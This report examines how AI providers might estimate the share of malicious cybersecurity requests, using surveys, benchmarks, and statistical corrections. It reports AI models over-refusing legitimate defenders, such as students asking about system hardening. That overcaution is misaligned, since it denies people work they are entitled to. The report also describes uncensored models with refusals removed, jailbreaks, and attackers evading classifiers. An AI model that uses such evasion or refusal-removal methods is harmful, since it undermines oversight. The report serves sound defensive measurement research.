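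Some attackers use AI without sending requests to an AI company. Developers of open-weight models publish the models themselves, so anyone with a good enough computer can run and alter them privately. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied "uncensored" models, which will produce malicious code, among other things. People make these by retraining, merging or compressing existing models. Lin and colleagues found criminals on underground forums sharing techniques and scripts for building cheap substitutes for commercial criminal AI services.

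In *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, the security company ThreatDown reports finding 6,644 models on the Hugging Face website in July 2026 with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse. People and programs had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. That figure doesn't show how many criminals use the models, because one automated system may fetch the same model every day, and many users want erotic fiction, a research subject or a model that doesn't lecture them.

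It is less clear how far attackers have moved to such models. Hughes and colleagues saw forum members turn to offline models after late 2024, when jailbreaks for mainstream models began to fail within days. A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working because nobody updates the model. But the members found offline models slower and much less capable. ThreatDown found that most "criminal AI" on sale was either a jailbroken mainstream model, resold access to one, or a fraud that delivered nothing. Buyers of the first two appear in a provider's traffic, though hundreds of them may share one account.

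The sources disagree about whether any malware carries its own model. ThreatDown writes that the newest variants run a model on the victim's machine, but Sophos cites an assessment by the intelligence company Recorded Future that found no confirmed example. Some malware does call a hosted model. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team linked to the Russian group APT28, used one to generate commands suited to each computer it had infected. The number of requests from such malware grows with the number of victims, and no person needs to type them.

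When attackers move to private models, a provider's base rate of malicious requests can fall even if the number of attacks stays the same. If a provider receives 1,000 malicious and 99,000 legitimate security requests, and half of the malicious ones move to private models, its malicious share falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Stricter safeguards could cause this fall, and the provider might mistake it for a success.

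### Asking about hacking indirectly

Few people will admit in a survey that they have broken into a computer. Social scientists have methods for asking such questions that protect each respondent and still produce an estimate of how many people have done it.

In a randomised response survey, respondents roll a die in private before answering a question such as "Have you used AI to get into a system without permission in the past year?" Those who roll a one answer yes, those who roll a six answer no, and everyone else tells the truth. A yes therefore doesn't prove that the person did it. Of 1,200 respondents, about 200 will have to say yes, 200 will have to say no and 800 will answer honestly. If 224 say yes, about 24 of them were among the 800 who answered honestly, which gives an estimate that 3% of respondents have used AI this way.

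The protection makes the estimate less precise. The 95% margin of error in this example is about 3.3 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. A direct question would have a margin of about one point, if people answered it truthfully. The method also depends on everyone following the rules. If ten of the people who rolled a one are unwilling to say yes, the estimate drops from 3% to under 2%.

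In a list experiment, which needs no die, researchers split the respondents at random and show one half four harmless statements, such as "I have used AI to summarise a security bulletin". The other half sees the same four plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.90 and 1.93, the difference suggests that the sensitive statement is true of 3% of people. But with 600 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be around 11 percentage points.

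Neither method would work on AI users in general, because attackers are too rare among them. To measure a share of 0.1% to within 0.1 percentage points, the survey with the die would need more than a million respondents. The survey could be useful in groups where unauthorised hacking is more common and people are willing to answer, such as students on hacking courses or members of bug bounty platforms. Bugcrowd's respondents were fairly frank even when asked directly, with 21% giving hacktivism as a reason for hacking and 10% giving power. These answers suggest that a well-designed question about unauthorised access might also get honest responses, although stating a motive isn't admitting a crime.

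Indirect questions protect the people who take a survey, but the results would still leave out professional criminals, who would never open it.

### A worked estimate

The estimate below covers one year and all hosted AI services together. "Low" and "high" refer to the malicious share, so the low column combines few attackers with many legitimate users. Each legitimate user is counted as having one account. Nearly all the inputs are assumptions, including the numbers of staff and developers.

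| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | Assumed conversion of Verizon's incidents |
| Share using hosted AI for attacks | 20% | 50% | 80% | Assumption |
| Accounts per attacker using AI | 1 | 2 | 5 | Assumption |
| Requests per attacker using AI | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | Verizon's 15 techniques, at an assumed 20 to 200 requests each |
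| Security staff and bug hunters | 6 million | 5 million | 4 million | Assumption |
| Share using AI for security | 82% | 47% | 28% | Bugcrowd; ISC2, in use or testing; ISC2, in use |
| Security requests per user | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | Assumption |
| Developers | 40 million | 30 million | 20 million | Assumption |
| Share making security requests | 70% | 50% | 30% | Assumption |
| Security requests per user | 200 | 100 | 50 | Assumption |

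In the middle column, 50,000 attackers use hosted AI. They hold 100,000 accounts and send 50 million requests. Among legitimate users, 2.35 million security staff and bug hunters send 2.35 billion requests, and 15 million developers send another 1.5 billion.

| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts | 4,000 | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Legitimate accounts | 32.9 million | 17.4 million | 7.1 million |
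| **Malicious share of accounts** | 0.01% | 0.6% | 22% |
| Malicious requests | 1.2 million | 50 million | 1.2 billion |
| Legitimate requests | 13 billion | 3.9 billion | 860 million |
| **Malicious share of requests** | 0.01% | 1.3% | 58% |

A range from 0.01% to 58% is almost too wide to be informative. Both ends are unlikely because each requires every input to be wrong in the same direction. The middle figure is also unreliable, since equally reasonable guesses would raise or lower it several-fold. The calculation is more useful for finding which guesses most affect the result. The next table does this by changing one input at a time and keeping the others at their middle values.

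| Input changed | Malicious share of requests |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 0.3% to 6.1% |
| Requests per attacker | 0.4% to 3.8% |
| Share of attackers using hosted AI | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| Share of security staff using AI | 0.9% to 1.7% |
| Requests per security worker | 1.0% to 1.8% |
| Requests per developer | 0.9% to 1.6% |

The number of attackers is the main cause of the spread in the estimates. It also has the largest effect on attackers' share of accounts, moving it from 0.1% to 2.8%. The share of security staff who use AI is the only input that comes directly from surveys, and it changes the result by at most a factor of two, so even a perfect survey of defenders would leave most of the uncertainty. A researcher with a limited budget would do better to count attackers or find out how many requests they send.

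That second number has to be an average, which depends on the heaviest users. Suppose 99 attackers send 100 requests each and one attacker, using a team of agents like those Sophos found, sends 100,000. The average is then about 1,100, although nearly everyone sends 100. Verizon's median of 15 techniques describes the typical attacker in its data, so it would not reflect such an outlier. Legitimate traffic has heavy users too. For example, a company's automated code scanner may send more security requests than its entire staff.

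In the middle column, developers are 86% of legitimate users but send only 39% of legitimate requests. Excluding them because they aren't security professionals would therefore raise the malicious share of accounts from 0.6% to 4.1%, but the malicious share of requests only from 1.3% to 2.1%.

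## Tests of whether malicious intent can be recognised

An AI company can estimate the number of attackers by reading a sample of its own security sessions and counting the malicious ones. The count is only as accurate as the reader's ability to recognise malicious intent, whether the reader is a security expert or another model. One way to test that ability is to look at how AI models treat people who certainly had no such intent.

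### Refusals at a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,390 single-message conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Some members of the team that won the 20th championship had never done security work before, according to UTSA's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup*. Students like these may word their requests differently from professionals.

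The researchers counted every refusal as a mistake because every user was a legitimate defender. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, using software that searched the replies for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and counted outright refusals, polite deflections and vague advice together. By this measure, Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current models.

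| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making a computer harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack terms | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
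| Without such a claim | 11.6% |
| With both attack terms and a claim | 50.0% |

Three of the researchers checked the software by reading 200 replies. The software had marked 100 of these as refusals and the readers marked 70, so the researchers call their rates upper bounds. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the checked sample seems to have had a far higher share of refusals than the full set. A simple random sample would have contained only about 24 marked replies. The published agreement figures imply that the software wrongly marked 35 replies in the sample and missed 5 real refusals. If 35% of marked replies and 5% of unmarked ones were wrong throughout, the full set would contain about 102 false refusals and 105 missed ones, which nearly cancel out.

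Some of the most striking rates come from few prompts. The percentages imply that about 120 prompts contained attack terms and only about ten of those also claimed authorisation, so the 50% refusal rate for that group probably represents around five refusals. Attack terms also explain less about refusals than the table suggests. When the researchers predicted refusals from attack terms and authorisation claims alone, their predictor ranked a refused prompt above an answered one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 83% with a numerical summary of each prompt's whole meaning.

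To test whether the claims themselves caused refusals, the researchers had a model rewrite the prompts without the claims. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a drop of about a dozen refusals. Part of the drop may have other causes. In the published example, the rewrite also changed the purpose from training "our cyber athletes" to enhancing "our skills". And if the researchers reran only the prompts that a model had refused, random variation in its answers could only lower the rate. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a post about the study, adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way.

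By design, the study includes no malicious prompts, so it measures errors on defenders but can't be used to estimate how many attackers there are. It also can't show whether a claim of authorisation is evidence for or against malicious intent. About 6% of the students' prompts contained one. If 20% of attackers' prompts did, such a claim would be a little over three times as likely in an attacker's prompt as in a student's, and a model would be right to become more suspicious. If only 2% did, it would be about a third as likely, and the model should become less suspicious. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learnt to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which would make sense in the first case but not in the second.

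Newer models respond to such claims in different ways. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same 50 security tasks with and without a preamble about a lab assignment, a company security team, a penetration test or a benchmark. Three models hardly changed. With a preamble, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests, down from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7% depending on the preamble. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, down from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. The preambles included no evidence of whether they were true.

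### How far experts agree

Saebo and colleagues also had three security experts rate 430 requests for a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw. The scale runs from 1, where the code only shows that an attacker could reach the flaw, to 4, where it is practically a working attack. Any two experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time. The researchers count ratings of 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky, and any two experts agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. About 63% of the requests ended up classed as risky, so two experts guessing in those proportions would have agreed about 54% of the time.

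These experts had detailed guidelines and a technical question to answer. Judging what a stranger wants is probably harder. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) had annotators infer the user's intent from the prompt alone and decide whether it was harmful. Their agreement was 0.55 (Cohen's kappa), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels matched earlier labels for the same prompts only 72% of the time. The prompts covered safety in general, not just security. The researchers had also trained a classifier to pick out difficult prompts, so agreement on ordinary traffic should be much better.

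Reviewers of ordinary security sessions would need to agree more often than the experts did about the risk line. If two reviewers disagreed at the experts' rate of 17.6%, and 1% of sessions were malicious, there would be over 17 disputed sessions for every malicious one. Even if they disagreed on only 2% of sessions, there would be two disputed sessions for every malicious one.

Some datasets have much cleaner labels because of how researchers built them. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) started with 300 real questions from a public security forum. Three experts reviewed each question independently, discussed their disagreements, and kept only the 150 on which all three agreed. A company estimating how much of its AI use is malicious can't drop the hard cases this way, since attackers may be concentrated among them. One of the 150 questions came from someone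 who said they were testing their own website and asked how to make login attempts appear to come from many addresses. The experts labelled it high-risk, which is reasonable for the technique but doesn't establish that the person was an attacker.

For *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote prompts with a benign, ambiguous or malicious purpose, and a second model checked that the purpose was recognisable. The researchers discarded sets of prompts that kept failing this check. Human annotators then confirmed nearly all of the intent labels. This shows that people recognise intent when a prompt expresses it clearly, but real attackers have good reason to leave it out of their prompts.

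Agreement among experts also doesn't show that they are right. Three experts could all take a session for routine testing when the user is preparing a break-in. The competition avoids this problem because the researchers knew who the users were.

### Harmful prompts and their harmless twins

Several benchmarks test whether a model can tell harmful security prompts from similar harmless ones. Uppaal and colleagues wrote three versions of each task, each with a different purpose. Saebo and colleagues wrote three requests about the same software flaw, asking the model to explain it, demonstrate it or exploit it. Other benchmarks include only harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *PurpCode* (2025) uses 750 benign prompts from the CyberSecEval collection that a model could mistake for attacks, and adds 589 short coding prompts of its own, called XSCode.

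| Test | Share of harmful or risky prompts, by design |
|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 0% |
| XSCode | 0% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | 33%, or 14% with the extra paraphrases of ambiguous prompts |
| Yang and colleagues | 33% |
| Saebo and colleagues | 33% to 67%, depending on where the risk line is |

None of these shares estimates how often attackers send requests. Researchers choose a balanced mix so that they can compare results across groups, and Yang and colleagues state that theirs does not "estimate production prevalence". Doubling the number of harmful prompts would raise the share even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

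The mix of requests can also distort test results. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) criticises benchmarks that combine requests to write malware with requests to explain a technique. If a model refused 95% of the malware requests and 10% of the explanation requests, its overall refusal rate would be 78% on a benchmark with 80% malware requests and 27% on one with 20%.

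A paired benchmark can estimate the likelihood ratio of a refusal, because that ratio compares refusal rates within each group and doesn't depend on the mix of requests. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra refused 3.8% of the lower-risk requests for a proof of concept and 12.8% of the higher-risk ones, a ratio of about 3.4. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk requests and 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, a ratio of about 0.8, so refusals were slightly more common when the request was less dangerous. Five other models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every request in both groups, which gives a ratio of 1 and no information about which group a request belongs to. Nearly all these refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models' own judgement, so they may reflect a deliberate decision to block the whole activity.

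These ratios describe how well a refusal separates risky tasks from safer ones. They would show how well it recognises malicious intent only if the harmful prompts resembled what attackers send. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that they often don't. One benchmark prompt they criticise is a request for step-by-step instructions for making money with ransomware. Their more realistic example is a question about whether it is possible to read data from a part of the Linux file system and search it for keys. A classifier that recognises the first kind of prompt may do far worse on the second, which an administrator could also send.

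### The limit on what text reveals

Suppose "find vulnerabilities in my code" makes up the same share of attackers' requests as of defenders'. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so reading it doesn't change the odds of malice. A better classifier wouldn't help, because both groups send the same words. Its recall on this request will equal its false positive rate whether it flags the request always, never or at random.

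Evidence from an account can still change the odds that it is malicious. In the example below, 10,000 accounts send this request in a month, and 100 of them are malicious.

| Evidence | Malicious accounts with it (of 100) | Legitimate accounts with it (of 9,900) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that such an account is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the request | 100 | 9,900 | 1 | 1% |
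| Recent logins to several unrelated companies' systems | 40 | 99 | 40 | 29% |
| A year of payments by company invoice | 3 | 5,940 | 0.05 | 0.05% |

The suspicious logins raise the probability from 1% to 29%. That may justify a closer look, but a ban would be wrong about seven times in ten, because consultants and firms that manage other companies' computers also log in this way. The payment history lowers the probability to 0.05%.

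For an account with both kinds of evidence, an analyst might multiply the two ratios to get 2, which gives a probability of about 2%. This is correct only if the two kinds of evidence are independent within each group. They may not be, because a thief who steals a key also gets the victim's payment history. If the three malicious accounts with a payment history were all stolen, and all three showed the suspicious logins, the probability would be nearly 5%.

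The text of a real request usually carries some information about intent, and an openly stated criminal plan is strong evidence of malice. But when 1% of requests are malicious, a clue must be 99 times as common in attackers' requests as in defenders' to raise the probability of malice to one half. A phrase that appears in 5% of attackers' requests would meet that threshold only if it appeared in about 0.05% of defenders' requests, and it would still be almost no help in identifying the other 95% of attackers' requests.

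### What a longer record adds

An attacker can spread a harmful project over many ordinary-looking requests, so reviewers should judge intent better with the whole conversation, and better still with the account's history or proof of authorisation. No published test seems to measure how much each of these improves accuracy on security requests.

The nearest evidence is about how models answer questions. Yang and colleagues asked eight models 75 of their questions, each first on its own and then within a prepared conversation that worked through the task in steps and ended with a request for another proof of concept. The conversation made the models more cautious with every kind of question.

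| Questions | Full help when asked directly | Full help after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99.5% | 90% |
| Ambiguous | 72% | 49.5% |
| High-risk | 51% | 32% |

With the added conversation, the models withheld full help from more of the high-risk questions, but they also withheld it from 20 of 200 benign ones, up from 1 in 200. The likelihood ratio of withheld help fell from 98 to about 7, although the first figure depends on a single benign case. The models became stricter but worse at telling high-risk questions from benign ones, though the different final request may explain part of the change. The researchers wrote the conversations themselves, and the extra turns contained no new evidence about who was asking. A real conversation might help the models tell the two apart, because it would contain facts about the user's target and purpose.

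An assistant's earlier replies can affect how a model responds, even when they are irrelevant to the user's intent. In one test, ambiguous requests received full help 75.3% of the time. This fell to 57.8% when Yang and colleagues inserted fake earlier replies refusing the request, and rose to 81.0% when the fake replies accepted it. A company that uses a model to label whole conversations should therefore check whether the label depends on the user's behaviour or only on the assistant's earlier decisions.

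### Judging activities or watching patterns

One response to these limits is to regulate activities instead of trying to infer intent. Linder and colleagues recommend this, and had experts label requests by content alone. OpenAI took a related approach with GPT-5, training it to judge whether its own answer would be safe instead of sorting users into good and bad. The model can then answer a dual-use question in general terms and leave out the dangerous details, so an attacker gains nothing by lying about their purpose. But Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to ambiguous prompts were still often unsafe, and that models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and helped with that.

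Rules about activities also treat a hired security tester and an attacker alike, as Anthropic's block on high-risk work on Fable 5 does. Applying the rules still requires judgement, since the experts in the study by Saebo and colleagues gave the same risk rating only about half the time. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the work by Linder and colleagues, acknowledges that their method relies on manual labels and treats each request in isolation.

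The opposing view is that a user's pattern of activity over time reveals enough to act on, even when single requests don't. OpenAI lists enforcement against actors as a safeguard for GPT-5.5, separate from the monitor that reads conversations. In February 2026, OpenAI described how one user's activity had exposed a large covert influence campaign. That case wasn't about hacking, but the same approach could work on an account that repeatedly returns to the same victim. However, published cases include only patterns that were clear enough to notice, and when an attacker uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the pattern.

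The two views conflict less than they seem to, because blocking a request and counting attackers are different tasks. A system often has only seconds to decide whether to block a request, and little information beyond the request itself, so a rule about activities may be the best it can do. Someone estimating the base rate can wait months and use all of the account's later activity, as well as reports from victims. For that purpose, the account's history is more useful, provided that the reviewer can mark a case as unclear.

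A company could test how much seeing the conversation and account history helps reviewers recognise malicious intent. It would select accounts whose purpose it had confirmed from outside evidence, such as a police investigation or a signed testing contract. One group of reviewers would see a single request from each account, another the whole conversation and a third the full history. The company would then compare recall and false positive rates across the groups. The test would probably overstate how well reviewers recognise attackers who haven't been caught, because all the malicious accounts in it would belong to attackers who have.

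## Correcting and combining the estimates

A company that knows how often its classifiers and reviewers are wrong can correct its counts for those errors. Epidemiologists have long done this with medical tests, and some social media companies do it when they estimate how many posts and videos break their rules. The same methods can turn imperfect evidence about AI traffic into a range, though often a wide one, for the base rate of malicious use.

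### From a flag rate to a base rate

With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

flag rate = b × r + (1 − b) × f = f + b × (r − f)

Solving for b gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

b = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978. Their paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The results below are for a classifier that flags 2.5% of sessions.

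| False positive rate | Recall | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 95% | 1.07% |
| 2.0% | 95% | 0.54% |
| 2.4% | 95% | 0.11% |
| 2.6% | 95% | −0.11% |
| 2.0% | 70% | 0.74% |

A change of less than one percentage point in the false positive rate changes the estimate tenfold, while a drop of 25 points in recall raises it by only about a third. Nearly all traffic is legitimate, so even a small error rate on it produces enough false positives to outnumber the malicious cases.

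The negative result is impossible, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that it means the chosen error rates could not have produced the observed flag rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to measure how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable for the central estimate, but a provider shouldn't conclude that it has no attackers, because the true false positive rate may be 2.4%.

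Even with a better classifier, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detected 93.1% of harmful chunks of agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of benign traces. If such a monitor flagged 5.5% of real traces and its false positive rate was exactly 5%, the base rate would be 0.57% with the higher recall and 0.74% with the lower. If the false positive rate was instead 4.5%, the first estimate would double to 1.1%.

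These recall figures are also for chunks, while the 5% limit is for whole traces. A monitor has many chances to flag a long malicious trace, so recall per trace is probably higher. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in its own correction, which combined a recall for patterns of errors with a flag rate for single turns of conversation. It therefore presents the result only as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

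### How many cases to check

Edwards and colleagues correct the results of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Their correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

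An AI company would need far more hand-checked cases. To measure a false positive rate of 2% to within 0.1 percentage points, it would have to run the classifier on about 75,000 sessions known to be legitimate. With 1,000 such sessions, the margin is about 0.9 points, and the 0.54% in the table could be anything from zero to 1.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the hand-checked cases between legitimate and malicious sessions in the way that makes the range as narrow as possible. For the classifier in the table, that means more than 99% of them should be legitimate.

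Simulation is a practical way to calculate the range. An analyst repeatedly draws plausible values for the flag rate, recall and false positive rate, applies the correction each time and reports the middle 95% of the results. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 200,000 draws, with a method that does not treat recall as exactly 100% when a classifier misses nothing in a small test. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's own formula for the range performs poorly. The simulation should also draw whole accounts instead of single sessions, because one attacker's sessions resemble each other and are not independent evidence.

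A classifier that blocks users is poorly suited to making these estimates. Anthropic, for example, deliberately raised the false positive rate of Fable 5's classifiers by building in a safety margin. To measure malicious use, a company could apply a much stricter cut-off to the same classifier's score, or use a separate model that blocks nobody.

### Error rates that don't carry over

The correction works only if the error rates apply to the traffic being corrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested AI models that grade other models' answers. For one grader, recall minus the false positive rate (r − f) was 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions but only 0.09 on another's. Using one set of error rates for both models can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which is better. The correction divides by r − f, so a mistake in the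 rates distorts the estimate more when the grader is worse. A security classifier's error rates could likewise differ between the short chats it was tested on and long coding sessions.

Fiedler found a method called PPI++ more stable. It starts with the malicious share in a hand-labelled sample of the traffic being measured, then adjusts for the difference between the classifier's flag rate on the sample and on all traffic. If reviewers find 100 malicious sessions in a random sample of 20,000, and the classifier flags 2.4% of the sample but 2.5% of all traffic, the sample probably contains slightly too few malicious sessions. Multiplying the 0.1-point difference by an adjustment factor of 0.2 raises the estimate from 0.50% to 0.52%. PPI++ needs new labels for each population, which makes it more expensive but harder to misuse.

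Changes over time raise the same difficulty. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) estimated how common toxic comments were each week on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. It treats choosing what to assume has stayed stable as a basic part of any such estimate. In an invented example, an audit in June finds that 20% of flagged sessions and 0.05% of unflagged ones are malicious. The flag rate is 2.5%, so the base rate is 0.55%. In July the flag rate rises to 3%, and nobody repeats the audit.

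| What stayed the same from June to July | Base rate in July |
|---|---|
| Malicious share of flagged and of unflagged sessions | 0.65% |
| Recall and false positive rate | 1.1% |
| Number of attackers and recall | 0.55% |

The second assumption fits an increase in attackers who behave as before. The third fits a classifier that has started flagging more harmless code, as Anthropic's did in July 2026. The company can't tell from the flag rate alone which assumption applies, so it has to label some July sessions.

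### Sampling by score

Reading sessions at random avoids most of these assumptions but is slow when attackers are rare. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules. An estimate with a relative error of no more than 20% requires finding roughly 100 violating videos. If 0.1% of videos break the rules, that would mean reviewing about 100,000 videos.

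YouTube therefore samples more heavily from items that a classifier scores highly, then weights each reviewed item by the number of items it represents. The example below applies this method to a million security sessions, of which reviewers read 10,000.

| Classifier score | Sessions | Reviewed | Found malicious | Each represents | Estimated malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
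| Medium | 90,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 45 | 900 |
| Low | 900,000 | 6,000 | 2 | 150 | 300 |

The estimated total is 3,200 malicious sessions, a base rate of 0.32%. The unweighted share of the reviewed sessions, 4.2%, would be far too high as an estimate of the base rate. The margin of error is about 19% of the estimate, compared with 35% for a random sample of 10,000 sessions.

If the company had reviewed only the high-score group, it would have missed 1,200 of the 3,200 malicious sessions, so the sample must include some unflagged traffic. A careful attacker tries to look harmless and so get a low score from the classifier. The estimate is also weakest in the low-score group, where finding a third malicious session would have added 150 to the total. Liu warns that the usual formulas understate the uncertainty when a group contains so few cases, and YouTube uses a different interval for that reason.

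A group's ideal sampling rate rises with the square root of its expected malicious share. In the example, that share is about 600 times as high in the high group as in the low group, so the high group's ideal sampling rate is about 25 times as high. The reviewers used a rate 30 times as high.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. For the same number of labels, it finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Every item has some chance of being selected, even if it has no score yet. In a simulation, making the scores much less accurate widened the range by 63% but hardly biased the estimate. Relying too heavily on the scores widened the range more, making it 2.9 times as wide at the most extreme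 setting as at the recommended one.

Attackers will adapt to the classifier, and Liu notes that people who break YouTube's rules may move to content that is harder to detect. One defence is to draw 10% to 50% of the sample at random, ignoring the classifier's score. If a fifth is drawn this way, no session can have more than five times the weight it would have in an ordinary random sample, so a few unexpected finds can't dominate the result. This helps against attackers who fool the classifier, but not against those who also fool the reviewers.

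### When a sample contains no attackers

A reviewer might read 3,000 random sessions and find nothing malicious. If b is the malicious share of all sessions, the chance of this is (1 − b)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when b is about 0.1%. In general, if n random sessions include no malicious ones, the 95% upper limit on b is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule of three, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

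The 0.1% limit is correct only if the reviewer would have recognised every attacker. If the reviewer's recall was 60%, the limit rises to about 0.17%. The sessions must also be independent. If the 3,000 sessions came from only 300 accounts, and each account was either entirely malicious or entirely legitimate, the limit would be about 1%.

Even a low limit on the malicious share can allow many malicious sessions when it applies to a large population. If security sessions are 4% of traffic and the 3,000 sampled sessions came from the other 96%, hidden malicious sessions could still equal 2.4% of security traffic. Lowering that figure to 0.1% would take a sample of 72,000 sessions with no attacker among them.

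An upper limit isn't a best guess either. For the same 3,000 sessions, two common ways of starting from no prior knowledge give average estimates of 0.033% and 0.017%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the upper limit in later decisions out of caution can backfire, and that analysts should state their prior beliefs and keep the whole distribution. This seems right for security traffic, since nobody seriously starts out thinking that a base rate of 90% is as likely as one of 1%.

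### Two detectors and their overlap

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases nobody has found. Biologists developed it for counting animals, and epidemiologists use it with overlapping lists of people. If one detector finds 200 malicious actors, a second finds 150, and 60 are on both lists, the second has found 30% of the first one's actors. If it also finds 30% of all actors, there must be 500:

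total = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two detectors have found 290 different actors, so 210 remain unknown.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the method: the lists are independent, the researchers can match cases between them, every case is equally likely to appear, and nobody enters or leaves the population. AI traffic could violate all four.

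The assumptions of independence and equal chances of detection are the hardest to satisfy, because detectors tend to catch the same easy cases. For example, in a population of 1,000 actors, 200 might be careless and 800 careful. The first detector catches 80% of the careless actors and 5% of the careful ones, or 200 in total. The second catches 55% and 5%, or 150 in total. Both catch the same 90 actors, 88 of them careless. The formula then gives an estimate of about 333, a third of the true number.

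A link between the lists has the same effect. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often the ones who report it to other registers. An AI company would have a similar link if it trained a classifier on cases that its investigators had found. The estimate can also be too high if a company bans actors as soon as the first detector finds them, because the second then has less chance to detect them. An overlap of 30 instead of 60 would give an estimate of 1,000.

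Matching is difficult when an actor has several accounts. If investigators fail to match 15 of the 60 shared actors, the estimate rises to 667.

*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that researchers can't test whether two lists are independent without a third. A third list, such as tips from outside companies, lets them model some of the dependence between lists. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* had three lists and could compare eight models. For an AI company, the larger problem is probably that its detectors miss the same actors, which lowers the estimate, so the result is best read as a likely minimum. Running both detectors on the same stored traffic keeps bans from removing actors between the two searches.

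### Labellers who disagree

All these methods need somebody to decide which cases are malicious, and security experts often disagree. One response is to assume that any labeller can be wrong, and to estimate each labeller's error rates along with the base rate. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers this problem for diseases that have no perfect test.

Two labellers' answers alone aren't enough to estimate the base rate. They provide three independent numbers (the shares that both, only the first and only the second call malicious), but there are five unknowns: the base rate, two recalls and two false positive rates. Three labellers provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which can be solved if the labellers' mistakes are independent. Two language models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement will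 make them seem more accurate than they are.

A company can at least publish a range, as with unclear sessions, by counting the disputed ones first as legitimate and then as malicious.

### Combining sources

Estimates of the base rate can differ by a factor of ten or more, so it makes sense to combine them on a logarithmic scale, where the midpoint between 0.01% and 1% is 0.1%. An ordinary average would be about 0.5%, and the lower figure would barely affect it.

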